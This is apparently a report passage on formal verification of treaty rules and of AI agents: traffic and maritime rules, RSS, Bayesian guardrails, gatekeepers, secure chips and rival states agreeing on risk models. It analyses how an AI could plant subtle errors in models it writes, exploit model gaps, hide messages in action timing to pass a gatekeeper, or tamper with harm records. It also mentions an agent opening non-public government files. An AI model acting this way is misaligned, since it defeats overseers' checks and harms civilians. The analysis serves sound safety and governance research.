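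Maierhofer and colleagues call the numbers "user-defined parameters". They include three seconds to restore a safe gap after another car cuts in, and at least three slow vehicles ahead for the traffic to count as congestion. Lawyers helped interpret the rules, but the numbers come from the researchers. The researchers also explain that traffic law is vague because courts have to judge cases with little evidence. They think precise rules now make sense because driverless cars record their surroundings.

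### Collision rules at sea

The international regulations for preventing collisions at sea, known as COLREGS, cover head-on, crossing and overtaking encounters between power-driven vessels. A vessel that has to give way must take "early and substantial action" when there is a risk of collision. The other vessel usually keeps its course and speed.

Krasowski and Althoff's *Temporal Logic Formalization of Marine Traffic Rules* (2021) wrote these rules with adjustable parameters and tested them on recordings of more than 1,200 vessels off the US coast. *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning* (2025) builds on their formulas and shows how the parameters affect the rules. An encounter exists when the other vessel's relative position, its heading and the possibility of a collision all meet the rule's conditions. The encounter must last for a set time before the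 duty to give way begins, so a longer set time means that "early" action can come later. "Substantial" becomes a required change of course, and "risk of collision" depends on the time horizon in the formula. The three rules for giving way share the same structure and differ mainly in their numbers.

Writing the rules formally also exposed a gap in the treaty. When three vessels meet, one may have to hold its course for the second and turn to avoid the third, and COLREGS doesn't say which duty comes first. Krasowski and Althoff (2024), in *Provable Traffic Rule Compliance in Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Open Sea*, therefore cover only encounters between two vessels, and argue that regulators need to fix the rules before autonomous ships can operate commercially. *Staying on Spec* (2026), which studies how to monitor compliance when measurements are uncertain, still defines every encounter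 as one between two vessels. States could face the same conflict. If A promises B to leave B's servers alone and promises C to stop attacks that come through those servers, A may be unable to keep both promises.

Krasowski and Althoff later trained an AI system to steer a vessel, letting it choose only actions that a program had verified against the formal rules. In tests on critical traffic situations it always complied and never collided, while systems trained without this restriction often broke the rules and collided. This is a small working gatekeeper for treaty rules, but its guarantee assumes open sea and perfect knowledge of the other vessel's position and speed. The study also leaves out the duty to keep a safe speed because it assumes the simulated vessel's own limits ensure this, although a ship's master would slow down in fog.

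### An industry standard without the numbers

Car companies had a practical reason to agree on formal rules, since each would have to defend its driving software after an accident. In 2017 Mobileye, an Intel company that makes driver-assistance systems, proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, present it as a transparent mathematical model of the minimum that every driverless car must satisfy. Its formula for a safe following distance is:

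`d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)² / (2·b_min) − v_f² / (2·b_max)`

`v_r` and `v_f` are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and `ρ` is the rear car's response time. The formula assumes the worst case, in which the rear car accelerates at `a` until it responds and then brakes at only `b_min`, while the front car brakes at `b_max`. If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero.

Suppose both cars travel at 30 metres per second (108 km/h), with `ρ` at 0.5 seconds, `a` at 2 m/s², `b_min` at 4 m/s² and `b_max` at 8 m/s². The rear car covers 15.25 metres before it responds and another 120.1 metres while braking, and the front car stops in 56.25 metres, so the safe distance is about 79 metres. If `b_min` rises to 6 m/s², the safe distance falls to about 39 metres.

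The other formulas give quite different answers for the same two cars.

| Source of the numbers | Reaction time | Braking, rear car | Braking, front car | Safe gap at 30 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rizaldi and colleagues, Vienna Convention | 0 s | 7.84 m/s² | 7.84 m/s² | Any gap |
| Maierhofer and colleagues, German motorways | 0.3 s | 10 m/s² | 10.5 m/s² | 11 m |
| Rizaldi and colleagues, overtaking example | 1 s | 8 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 30 m |
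| RSS with the illustrative numbers above | 0.5 s | 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 79 m |

The rows use the same braking physics but different parameter values. Engineers can measure `b_max`, which describes how hard cars can brake, but `b_min` also reflects how hard a following car should be expected to brake, which is partly a choice about who has to be careful. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) similarly notes that the line RSS draws between assertive and aggressive driving depends on what a particular society accepts.

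*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) describes a machine-checked proof that cars following the RSS rule for driving in a lane do not collide. But no car can prevent every collision that others might cause, so RSS promises only that a driverless car will never *cause* an accident, as *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2018) explains. In *Vision Zero* (2019), a paper on extending RSS to human drivers, the guarantee holds when every driver follows the rules.

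Mobileye's competitors were unlikely to adopt its formula as the industry's rule, but they did agree on something more limited through the IEEE, an engineers' association that publishes technical standards. IEEE 2846, published in April 2022, sets out a minimum set of assumptions about other road users that developers must consider when building a safety model for automated driving. IEEE's *Overview of P2846* (2022) gives the example of whether to consider that a pedestrian might suddenly jump into the road, or only what is "reasonably foreseeable". The standard also describes methods for checking that a model considers the required assumptions. Competitors shared the work. In June, IEEE (2022) reported that the acting chair came from Waymo and the secretary from Uber, and that the outgoing chair was taking a new post at Intel.

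The standard doesn't fix the values. Two developers could both comply, one assuming that the car in front can brake at 6 m/s² and the other assuming 10. The working group also published a review of research on how road users move, which gives developers common evidence. A separate document, IEEE 3321 (IEEE, 2024), recommends ways to find values for a given situation and to check them by analysing what the model does. The companies have therefore agreed on a list of assumptions and a procedure for choosing the numbers, but not on the numbers.

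### Targeting law

The work closest to the problem of "attack" concerns the law on choosing targets in war. *Model of a military autonomous device following International Humanitarian Law* (Zurek, Kwik and van Engers, 2023) sets out the legal tests and variables that a military device would need to stay within that law, and the structure of a hypothetical system that applies them. Their position paper, *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices*, proposes combining written rules with components that learn from data.

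They leave the decision to use the device to people. Whether a commander should delegate a task to it "remains a question of military judgment", and the commander is still responsible for knowing how reliable it is, predicting roughly how it will behave, considering how the enemy might interfere with it, and keeping enough control over its use.

This framework is a design, so it has no compliance rate like those for drivers. A program that applied the rule against excessive civilian harm without human help would also need some way to weigh that harm against military advantage. Engineers could look up tyre friction, but no similar table exists for military advantage. The framework is meant to help an army follow its own legal obligations, so no enemy had to agree to its interpretation of them.

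### What rivals could borrow

A and B could follow the IEEE group and first write the structure of a rule, listing every number it needs, which would at least show them what remains to be settled. They could also publish the proofs and run the formulas on awkward cases before signing. Researchers working on traffic and maritime rules discovered this way that a formula for "as soon as possible" was too strict and that COLREGS has no rule for encounters among three vessels.

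But the traffic researchers had a great advantage because nobody wants a collision. Both drivers may be hurt if a formula for safe distance is wrong, so both gain from correcting it. With a formula for "attack", A may gain from a gap while B may be the only one hurt.

A car that follows one vehicle is usually in front of another, so a company that argues for short following distances exposes its own customers to cars close behind them, which gives it a reason to choose a fair distance. A's agent and B's hospitals never swap roles in this way, although B may have an agent of its own. This incentive would apply more strongly to the two states if their agents and networks were more alike.

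The phrase "reasonably foreseeable" is another obstacle because it lets developers ignore behaviour that is possible but very unlikely, such as a pedestrian leaping into the road for no reason. But a rival may behave in unlikely ways on purpose, as in the repeated 59-minute outages at B's bank, much like a driver who brakes to cause a crash.

Traffic researchers had recordings of ordinary driving, so they could see that their rules would classify most motorway drivers as violators. States, however, keep most of their cyber operations secret. A and B could each privately test a draft formula on their own past operations, but a state that found many violations might ask for looser limits without saying why.

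## Ways for rivals to agree on a model

A and B still disagree on `p`, the chance that a takedown knocks out a civilian service. A puts it at 1 in 100,000 and B at 1 in 10,000. Under the 1% annual limit, A's estimate caps takedowns at 1,005 a year and B's caps them at 100, while A wants 200.

"Agreeing on a model" could mean at least five things, and some require much more common ground than others.

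| Form of agreement | What A and B must share | Takedowns allowed each year |
|---|---|---|
| One common model | The vocabulary, the dynamics and every number | Between 100 and 1,005, depending on the agreed `p` |
| Two national models, and an action must pass both | The specification, and a way to run both checks | 100 |
| A narrow core of agreed facts, with anything possible outside it | A short list of facts | Only those that the core shows to be safe |
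| A common language and proof checker | A file format and a small program | 1,005, by A's own model |
| Several models weighted by evidence | The list of models, their starting weights and the data | 100, until evidence discredits B's model |

### One common model

A single model is the easiest to use, because one verifier gives one answer, which both states have agreed in advance to accept. A and B must first settle on one value of `p`. They could compromise by averaging their estimates, but the result depends on which average they use. The ordinary average is 5.5 in 100,000, which allows 182 takedowns a year, fewer than A wants. The geometric mean, which treats the two estimates as wrong by the same factor, is about 3.2 in 100,000 and allows 317, enough for A's agent to do its planned work. Each state would therefore prefer the average that suits it.

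Once the states share a model, the main danger is a mistake that both have made. Suppose neither set of engineers knows that a company handling ambulance calls in B rents space on ordinary web servers. The shared model will miss the risk to those calls, and there is no second model to reveal it. The state that writes the first draft also has an advantage, because it chooses the variables and the other state mostly reacts to them.

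### Two models and the incentive to exaggerate

A and B could instead keep their own models and allow the agent to take only actions that pass verification under both. This amounts to a credal set with two members, since the guarantee has to hold under each model. Neither state has to accept the other's estimate, and if an error in one model lets a harmful action pass, the action is still blocked if it fails under the other.

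A and B still have to agree on the specification, and they need a way to run B's check. B could give A a copy of its model. Otherwise A would have to send each planned takedown to a checker in B, which would reveal to B which hostile servers A had found.

Under this rule the stricter model always sets the cap, so A's agent can carry out up to 100 takedowns a year. A gains nothing by understating `p`, but B gains by overstating it. If B submits a model with a risk of 1 in 1,000, the cap falls to 10. If B claims a risk above 1 in 100, the agent can't carry out any takedowns. B suffers the outages and gets little benefit from the takedowns, so it loses almost nothing when the cap falls.

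A would find it hard to prove that B was exaggerating. Ruling out a risk of 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence requires about 3,000 takedowns without an outage. At 10 takedowns a year, that would take 300 years. Ruling out B's sincere estimate would require about 30,000 takedowns, which would also take 300 years at 100 a year. A higher claimed risk can be refuted with fewer takedowns, but it also reduces the number of takedowns each year.

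Each side has less to gain from exaggerating if the same model also binds its own systems. Suppose B has its own agent that disables hijacked servers in A, and the treaty applies one value of `p` to takedowns in either country. If B claimed that `p` was 1 in 1,000, the number of takedowns allowed to its own agent would fall from 100 to 10. Car companies have a similar reason not to exaggerate when they argue about following distances, because their own cars would have to keep the agreed distance too.

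How well this works depends on how much B needs its agent. If B wants 90 takedowns a year, exaggerating the risk would lose it most of them, but if it wants only eight, it can exaggerate without losing any. B could also claim, perhaps truthfully, that its hospitals run older software than A's, so the higher risk applies only to takedowns in B. The treaty could require the same risk estimate for both countries unless a state proves a difference by testing. This would discourage false claims, but a state with fragile hospitals would have to reveal their weaknesses to get proper protection.

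Another check is to add a neutral body's estimate and take the median of the three. If the neutral estimate is 3 in 100,000, the cap is 335. B can raise its own estimate from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 without changing the median, and A gains nothing by lowering its estimate to zero. Social choice theorists value the median for this reason. But both states would try to influence the neutral body. It would also need access to B's networks to produce a good estimate.

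### Agreeing on less

Two of the five forms avoid the dispute over `p`. In the first, A and B agree on a narrow core of facts and let the model allow any behaviour outside it. For example, B could publish a list of abandoned servers, and the core could say that nobody uses a server on the list and that a takedown affects only the server it targets. For any other server, the model allows that a takedown could shut down a hospital. A's agent could then disable the listed servers without anyone estimating a probability.

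The drawback is that the core may permit A to do very little. If B lists 60 of the 200 servers that A expects to target, A has to deal with the other 140 by other means, such as asking B's police. B also has a reason to list as few as possible, since every omission restricts A. Even a small core can be wrong, because the list may be out of date, or two services may share hardware, so taking down one can affect the other.

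The core lets the states negotiate in small steps. Each fact they add makes some more actions provably safe, so A can work out what a fact is worth to it before offering something in return. For example, if B confirms that it has seized another 40 servers from criminals, A knows that this could make up to 40 more takedowns provably safe.

A and B could agree on even less by sharing only a formal language and a proof checker. Each state would write its own model, and the other could check that the claimed results follow from it. B could also rerun A's proof with B's own value of `p`. This reveals little and commits neither side to anything. Dalrymple wanted something close to this from the open-source tools in the Safeguarded AI thesis, although he also wanted internationally agreed norms.

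But the certificate may be worthless to B, because A can choose a model in which takedowns never cause outages. It can be worthless in subtler ways too:

- If A's assumptions contradict each other, ordinary logic allows anyone to prove anything from them, including that the agent is safe. The checker will accept the proof because every step is valid. B should therefore ask A for an example of a possible world in which all the assumptions hold at once.
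- The two states may use the same name for different things. A's file might define `civilian_service` to exclude any server that the army partly rents, and B might not notice if it reads only the theorem.

### Weighting models by evidence

The remaining form keeps several models and uses evidence to judge how seriously to take each one. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) compares the problem to a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the data. One member is right, but nobody knows which one. A majority vote could overrule the member who correctly predicts harm, so it is safer to go by the highest risk predicted by any member whose theory is still plausible.

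To make "plausible" precise, they give each theory `i` a starting weight `P(i)`. After each observation, Bayes' rule raises the weights of theories that predicted it well and lowers the others. They then rank the theories by weight. A theory stays in the plausible set `I_α` if it has at least a fraction `α` of the combined weight of itself and all the theories ranked above it. The bound is:

`Pr[H | i*, x, Z] ≤ max over i in I_α of Pr[H | i, x, Z]`

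`H` is the harm, `x` is the proposed action and its context, `Z` is all the data so far, and `i*` is the true theory. So the true risk is no higher than the highest risk predicted by any plausible theory. With probability at least `1 − δ`, this holds for every action at every time. It requires three conditions:

- The states can put the theories in a list, which may be infinitely long.
- The true theory is on the list and has a starting weight above zero.
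- `α` is smaller than `δ` times the true theory's starting weight.

The observations don't have to be independent, which matters because an agent's own actions affect what it sees next. For independent observations from one fixed source, Bengio and colleagues have a simpler rule, which is to multiply each theory's weight by the risk it predicts and use the theory with the largest product. With enough data, that theory's prediction is at least as high as the true risk, but they don't show how much data is enough.

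Suppose A and B give their two models equal weight and accept a 5% chance that the bound fails, so `α` must be just under 2.5%. The agent proposes a plan of `N` takedowns for the year. While B's model is in the plausible set, it determines the highest predicted risk, and the cap is 100. B's model drops out after about 40,700 takedowns without an outage, which would take some 400 years at that cap. If A and B instead averaged the two predictions by weight, the cap would start at 183, but the average could understate the true risk.

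Tests on a copy of B's networks would make this method much more useful, since 40,700 simulated takedowns might take only days. They would also expose exaggeration quickly. If A's estimate is right, a model with a risk of 1 in 1,000 would be ruled out after about 3,700 clean tests.

The starting weights matter less than the states might expect. If A insisted on giving B's model only 1%, the condition on `α` would require it to be below 0.05%, because B's model might be the true one. B's model would then be dropped after about 33,400 clean takedowns instead of 40,700. If A could lower the weight without lowering `α`, B's model would be excluded from the start, so B should insist on the condition.

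Bengio and colleagues tested the bound on a simulated agent that chose among 10 options for up to 25 rounds. A run ended early, in an "explosion", if the agent received too large a reward. Over 10,000 runs, the results depended heavily on `α`. With a very small `α`, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With `α` close to 1, it rejected few actions and explosions were frequent. Even a guardrail that used the true theory did badly when it accepted a 10% risk per action, because over 25 actions that gives a 93% chance of an explosion. For the same reason, A and B are right to set their limit per year instead of per takedown.

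The condition that the true theory is on the list is the hardest to meet. If neither state's model includes the ambulance company, the guarantee doesn't apply, however much data the states collect. Bengio and colleagues also list computing the weights as an open problem. They expect to estimate them with neural networks, and ask how to keep the agent from learning to exploit errors in the estimate. A and B would also have to decide who trains those networks.

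The method also relies on honest data. An outage is ten times as likely under B's model as under A's, so one reported outage offsets about 25,600 clean takedowns, whether it happened or B invented it. Bengio and colleagues consider a related problem, in which an AI system tampers with the records of harm. As long as the records are accurate, the data cannot distinguish the theory that `H` means "harm happened" from the theory that `H` means "someone recorded harm". With a small enough `α`, both theories stay in the plausible set, and the system can treat tampering as a harm to avoid. This restrains A's agent but does not stop B's officials from inventing outages.

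### Bargaining over outcomes

So far, A and B have taken the 1% limit as fixed. Dalrymple's Open Agency Architecture, an early plan that his Safeguarded AI thesis superseded, included a step for bargaining over what the parties want. Its structure was roughly as follows:

1. People build a formal world model with help from AI, and the model predicts which outcomes follow from which actions.
2. Each stakeholder states how much it values each outcome.
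3. A program called a bargaining solver searches for a compromise among those valuations.
4. AI systems look for a policy that achieves the compromise, and a verifier checks it against the world model before anyone uses it.

Dalrymple hoped that a short list of features people could understand would be enough to limit the worst harms and guarantee a minimum of good outcomes, such as resources that keep everyone at or above their previous standard of living. He did not expect the parties to formalize everything they cared about.

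The plan separates predictions from preferences, so A and B could value a clinic's booking system differently without disputing how often takedowns break it. But the solver needs the predictions as input. Suppose the states drop the 1% limit and let A pay B for each takedown. A values a takedown at 1 unit, and B counts an outage as a loss of 5,000 units. By B's estimate of `p`, B loses an average of 0.5 units per takedown, so the two states together gain 0.5.

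A rule that the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950 would split the gain equally in this case. A would pay B 0.75 per takedown, which is 0.5 to cover the expected loss plus half of the remaining 0.5. By A's estimate, the expected loss is 0.05, so the payment would be 0.525. A and B would therefore still argue about `p`, now because the payment depends on it.

But payment does change B's incentive. B's payment rises with its estimate until the estimate reaches 1 in 5,000, where the expected loss equals A's whole benefit. Above that there is no deal, so B would do best to exaggerate by slightly less than a factor of two. If it claimed 1 in 1,000, as it might under the two-model rule, it would receive nothing.

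The result also depends on the example's assumption that A would carry out no takedowns if the states failed to agree. If A could carry them out anyway, an agreement would create no gain to split, so the rule would give B no payment and the bargaining solver would leave A's existing advantage in place.

### The Gaia Network

Other researchers proposed a decentralised variant, the Gaia Network. It would have many small models maintained by different people, instead of the one large model in Dalrymple's plan, and would link them somewhat like pages on the web. Each model covers a specific thing, such as a farm or a power station, and updates its predictions by approximate Bayesian inference. Several models of the same thing can compete, and users choose the one that predicts best for them. The models also measure the value of information in a common unit, so that their owners can trade information.

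Its proponents argue that organisations would have business reasons to join, and that the network could start before everything is formalized. They built a prototype that advises farmers on soil health and carbon storage, and report a successful pilot. But they had not fully implemented the economic system or the part rivals would need most, the methods for deciding whom to trust.

A and B could use such a network without accepting each other's models, since B could host a model of its own networks and answer A's questions about them. But competition improves models only when users can see which ones predict well. A farmer can check a harvest forecast every autumn, whereas A and B would wait centuries to find out whose outage predictions were right. B might also want its model to be wrong.

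### Secret networks and AI-written models

These arrangements would work better with more detail about B. Suppose only 1% of the hijacked servers support a civilian service, and disabling one of those has a 1 in 100 chance of causing an outage. B's overall estimate of 1 in 10,000 is then correct. A model that identified those servers would let A's agent avoid them and disable the rest without limit, with no risk to B's civilians. But A could also use that model as a target list, so B has reason to keep its estimate coarse even when a detailed one would benefit both sides.

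B could keep the detailed model at home and answer a yes-or-no question about each planned takedown. A could ask about every server and reconstruct the list from the answers, so the states would need to limit the number of questions. With 20,000 hijacked servers and a limit of 200 questions a year, A would learn about 1% of the answers each year. B would also learn from the questions what A had detected, and could warn the criminals if its government tolerated them.

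Secure multi-party computation lets two parties compute a result from private data while each learns only the result. A could get its answer without seeing B's list, and B wouldn't learn which server A had asked about. However, it doesn't ensure that the data is true. B could label its military command servers as clinics, and the computation would then protect them. B could at least publish a cryptographic fingerprint of its list in advance, so that it couldn't secretly change the list after an outage. Inspectors from a third state could then check a random sample of entries.

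Rivals also have to worry about who wrote the model. People are unlikely to write a detailed model of a country's power, water and hospital networks by hand, so A and B would probably both use AI. A small program can check a proof written by an untrusted machine, but no program can check in the same way that a model matches the real world. A's AI could write a million accurate lines and one that understates the risk when a server has an unusual combination of properties. B's experts could read the model for months without noticing that line, and A's agent could later exploit that combination.

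B can reduce this danger by having its own AI write a second model, then using a search program to find cases where the two disagree, especially those where A's model predicts a much lower risk. This works well for planted errors, which B's AI has no reason to repeat, but less well for honest mistakes, because two AI systems that learned from similar data may overlook the same things.

Even without bad faith, A's agent may come to predict B's networks better than the agreed model does, and its search for effective plans will tend to find the model's errors. A has little reason to report those errors. The states could require A to disclose any prediction by its agent that differs from the agreed model's, but B would need a way to see the agent's predictions.

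### Where states could negotiate

The United States and China have begun talks that touch on parts of this problem. In September 2026 they held their first dialogue on AI within their regular trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent chaired it. When Xi Jinping visited Washington later that month, the two governments announced further rounds and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other.

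They announced the dialogue under different names. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, in which the White House calls it the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese State Council calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, although researchers usually reserve the word for systems far more capable than people. China's foreign ministry said that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*

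A formal model could use both names as labels for the same definition. The larger problem is that neither text defines an incident. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo says that a likely trigger is an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. These views resemble, respectively, the access and physical-effect definitions of "attack". The OpenAI agent that opened non-public files on an Australian government portal would trigger a notification under Triolo's test but probably not under Chan's.

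Triolo also thinks that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, and that how long the channel lasts would depend on how they protect sensitive information. If it works, the channel could help settle disputes over facts, such as whether an agent caused an outage, but it would not give the governments a shared estimate of how likely the next outage is.

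Bessent described a somewhat broader agenda on 10 November, when he said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This comes closest to agreeing on a common language but not on content, since two governments can use the same testing methods and still disagree about which results are acceptable.

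Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen that month. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that Bessent said afterwards the two leaders had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". But no written statement from the talks includes the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Chinese embassy said more generally that AI should be "always under human control", according to The Standard's *Trump says he and China's Xi want moderate AI rules*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that the governments still have to decide which operations are "major" and how much human involvement is enough. A verifier would need both answers before it could check compliance.

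The governments scheduled the next round of the AI dialogue for 27 November, according to the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News. Their armed forces hold separate talks on preventing accidents and communicating in a crisis. These talks have not yet produced a planned memorandum on accident prevention. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) attributes part of the delay to differing views within the US administration.

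China wants the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI, as its foreign ministry repeated in Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). In August 2025 the General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members serve in a personal capacity and review research on AI's opportunities and risks. Their annual reports are supposed to inform policy without prescribing it. The United States voted against appointing the members in February 2026, and Trump has since said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation".

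The panel's experts don't represent their governments, so it might be able to supply the neutral third estimate, but its mandate covers only non-military uses of AI. It reviews published research and has no right to inspect B's networks, so its estimate of `p` would depend on what B had chosen to publish.

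## What a certificate tells a rival about the system in use

Suppose A and B agree on a model in which each takedown has a 1 in 20,000 chance of knocking out a civilian service in B. The 1% annual limit then allows 201 takedowns, and A's agent needs 200. A sends B a certificate that the agent stays within the limit, and B's proof checker accepts it. B now knows that a policy meets the limit under the model, but the safety of its hospitals depends on what A's machines actually do.

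B can rely on the certificate only if five other things are also true.

| What B needs to be true | What could establish it | How mature it is |
|---|---|---|
| The proof is about A's agent | A fingerprint of the network, or a gatekeeper in front of it | Fingerprints are routine, but proofs about whole networks work only for small networks and narrow properties |
| A's machines run that agent | Secure chips that report what they run, or inspectors | Such chips are on sale, but a state might be able to break them |
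| Every action that matters goes through the gatekeeper | Formally verified software that controls the agent's only way out | Engineers have tested verified components on real vehicles |
| The gatekeeper's inputs are true | Tamper-evident sensors, and a second source that B controls | These help against altered sensors, but not against staged events |
| A has no second, unchecked agent | Inspections, chip tracking and whistleblowers | Inspections could start now, but remote tracking needs better chips |

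Doubts about these conditions can easily matter more than the certified risk, which here is 0.995% a year. Suppose B thinks there is a 10% chance that at least one condition is false, and that the annual risk of an outage would then be 50%. B's estimate of the annual risk is 0.9 × 0.995% + 0.1 × 50%, or about 5.9%. An agent with half the certified risk would lower that estimate by less than half a percentage point, whereas reducing B's doubt from 10% to 5% would lower it by about 2.5 points.

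### Proving properties of a whole network

It is easy to identify which network a proof is about, but much harder to produce the proof. To identify the network, A can compute a short number, or fingerprint, from its parameters and put it in the certificate. Cryptographic functions make it practically impossible to find two networks with the same fingerprint.

Researchers compare the best tools for such proofs in an annual competition. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report the latest results in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Each task consists of a network, a set of inputs, a condition on the outputs and a time limit. The tool has to prove that every input in the set gives an output that meets the condition, or find an input whose output doesn't.

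The strongest tools calculate bounds for each layer of the network and split the problem into cases when the bounds are too loose. For example, take a tiny network with one input `x` between −1 and 1, and two neurons. One neuron outputs `x` when `x` is positive and zero otherwise. The other outputs `−x` when `x` is negative and zero otherwise. The network adds the two outputs, and the tool must prove that the sum never exceeds 1.5. Each neuron outputs at most 1, so simple bounds only limit the sum to 2, which is too loose. The tool then splits on the sign of `x`. If `x` is positive, the second neuron outputs zero, and if `x` is negative, the first does, so the sum is at most 1 in both cases, which proves the condition. In a real network every split can double the number of cases, so the tool runs out of time unless its bounds settle most cases early.

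The winner in 2026, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks in the main track, or about 94%. It proved the condition in 1,982 of them and found a counterexample in 1,182. The networks and conditions were mostly like these:

| What the network does | Parameters | What the tools try to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Classifies sentences that a language model has turned into numbers | 4,000 | Every point in a box around a sentence's rewordings gets the right class |
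| Advises aircraft on turns to avoid collisions | 13,000 | The advice meets set conditions over ranges of five inputs |
| Predicts settings for a power grid | 4,000 to 680,000 | The settings break the grid's constraints by no more than a tolerance |
| Labels images, with the design that underlies language models | 68,000 to 76,000 | The label survives a change of up to 1/255 in every pixel |
| Labels images, with an older design | 138 million | The label survives changes to anything from one pixel to all of them |

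GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion parameters, more than a thousand times as many as the largest network here. The proofs are also far from covering a language model. In the sentence task, a large model first turns each sentence into numbers, and the proof covers only the small network that classifies those numbers.

Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, counted 8 teams and 16 benchmarks in the main track, and a year later there were 11 teams and 24 benchmarks. But the largest network, with 138 million parameters, comes from a 2022 benchmark, so the maximum size has not grown with the number of entrants.

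Engineers can train networks to be easier to verify, but the networks then perform worse. One image classifier in the 2026 competition labels 83.5% of test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove that the label stays correct under small changes to the image for 66.0%. For a network trained to withstand changes four times as large, the corresponding figures are 57.2% and 35.5%. A would be reluctant to accept such a loss in an agent that defends its computer networks.

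B also can't check most of the tools' verdicts for itself. Ladner and colleagues describe requiring tools to produce proofs when they find no violation as a longer-term goal. Until then, B has to trust A's tool, or get a copy of A's network and run its own. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample, and the tool in fourth place did so 94 times. The true number of errors may be higher, because the organisers generally don't know the right answers. When a tool wrongly reports no violation, they catch it only if another tool finds a counterexample.

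Many tools also assume exact arithmetic, but chips round their results, so the network in the proof differs from the network on the chip. The organisers had to fix the software version and hardware type for checking counterexamples, because an input very close to the boundary could pass on one setup and fail on another.

### Checking each action instead

With a gatekeeper, A doesn't have to prove anything about its neural network. For each takedown, the gatekeeper needs to check only one target, one method and the current state of the model, however large the agent is. A can also replace the agent without a new proof, as long as the gatekeeper stays the same. This suits A's agent because at 200 takedowns a year, the gatekeeper could spend hours on each one.

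A limit on total risk is harder for the gatekeeper to enforce, because it has to keep a record of what it has already allowed. After 201 takedowns in a year, it must refuse the next one. Two copies of the system with separate counters could each stay within the limit but together exceed it, so B would also need to know how many gatekeepers exist.

An action can also be harmless now and make harm unavoidable later. Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* describes a design that deals with this by pairing a capable controller with a simple, cautious one. Before each action, the gatekeeper checks whether the cautious controller could still bring the system back to safety afterward. This may require looking only about two steps ahead, which is much easier than proving that the capable controller is always safe. If A's agent blocks traffic to a server in B, the cautious controller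 can lift the block if a clinic goes offline. But the gatekeeper should refuse to let the agent wipe the server's disk, because nothing could reverse that in time.

Ammann also says some critics worry that a very capable AI could hide dangerous effects inside solutions that pass verification. A's gatekeeper checks takedowns against the agreed model, so it would not detect a message to another program encoded in the timing of takedowns. It also wouldn't check a persuasive report that leads A's officers to attack B themselves, unless the states had agreed that such reports need checking.

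### Whether A's machines run what A certified

B also has to know that the system in the proof is the system in use. Dickson's example is a DNA synthesiser that comes with a proof that it can't make harmful DNA. Even if the proof is valid, a buyer has no simple way to tell whether the machine's circuits match the ones in the proof, or whether someone has added a backdoor. To check, the buyer might need the full design documents and permission to take the machine apart. People who use a chatbot over the internet have no machine to inspect.

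One answer is a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a chip that can keep its contents hidden from the machine's owner and sign a statement about which code it has loaded. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest using these environments to show that a country evaluates and deploys the same model. NVIDIA's AI chips support them under the name "confidential computing". A could use the same method to show that its gatekeeper is the one B has checked. But anyone who extracts the chip's secret key can sign false statements. A would have physical possession of the chips, and Scher and Thiergart warn that existing chips may not be secure enough against well-resourced states.

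A proposal called Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees, or FlexHEGs, would be stronger. It would put a secure processor beside each AI chip to record what is in the chip's memory or control which other chips it can communicate with. The processor would sit in an enclosure that destroys the chip if someone tampers with it. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could probably design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. They also wrote that the vast majority of the mechanisms they reviewed still needed years of research.

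Less advanced methods can replace some of this technology if A allows more access. Scher and Thiergart describe re-running part of a data centre's declared work in a second data centre that both sides trust. Suppose A secretly used a different network for 10 of its 200 takedown decisions, and its answers in those cases differed from the declared network's. If inspectors re-ran 40 of the 200 decisions, chosen at random, they would have about a 90% chance of catching at least one of the 10. But no such data centre exists yet, and A's records would have to be complete.

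There is better evidence that software can force every action through one gatekeeper. A US military research programme called HACMS built vehicles with formally verified components, including seL4, a small operating-system core. According to Ammann's 2026 thesis, these components withstood sustained expert attempts to break in, including on a helicopter that carries people. If A ran its agent on such a system, and the only outside connection went through the gatekeeper, the agent could not send a command any other way. The proof doesn't cover an engineer who plugs in another cable, so B would still want inspectors or cameras. Ammann also notes that the effort needed for such proofs has historically scaled poorly with system size, which is a reason to keep the gatekeeper small.

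### False inputs and hidden agents

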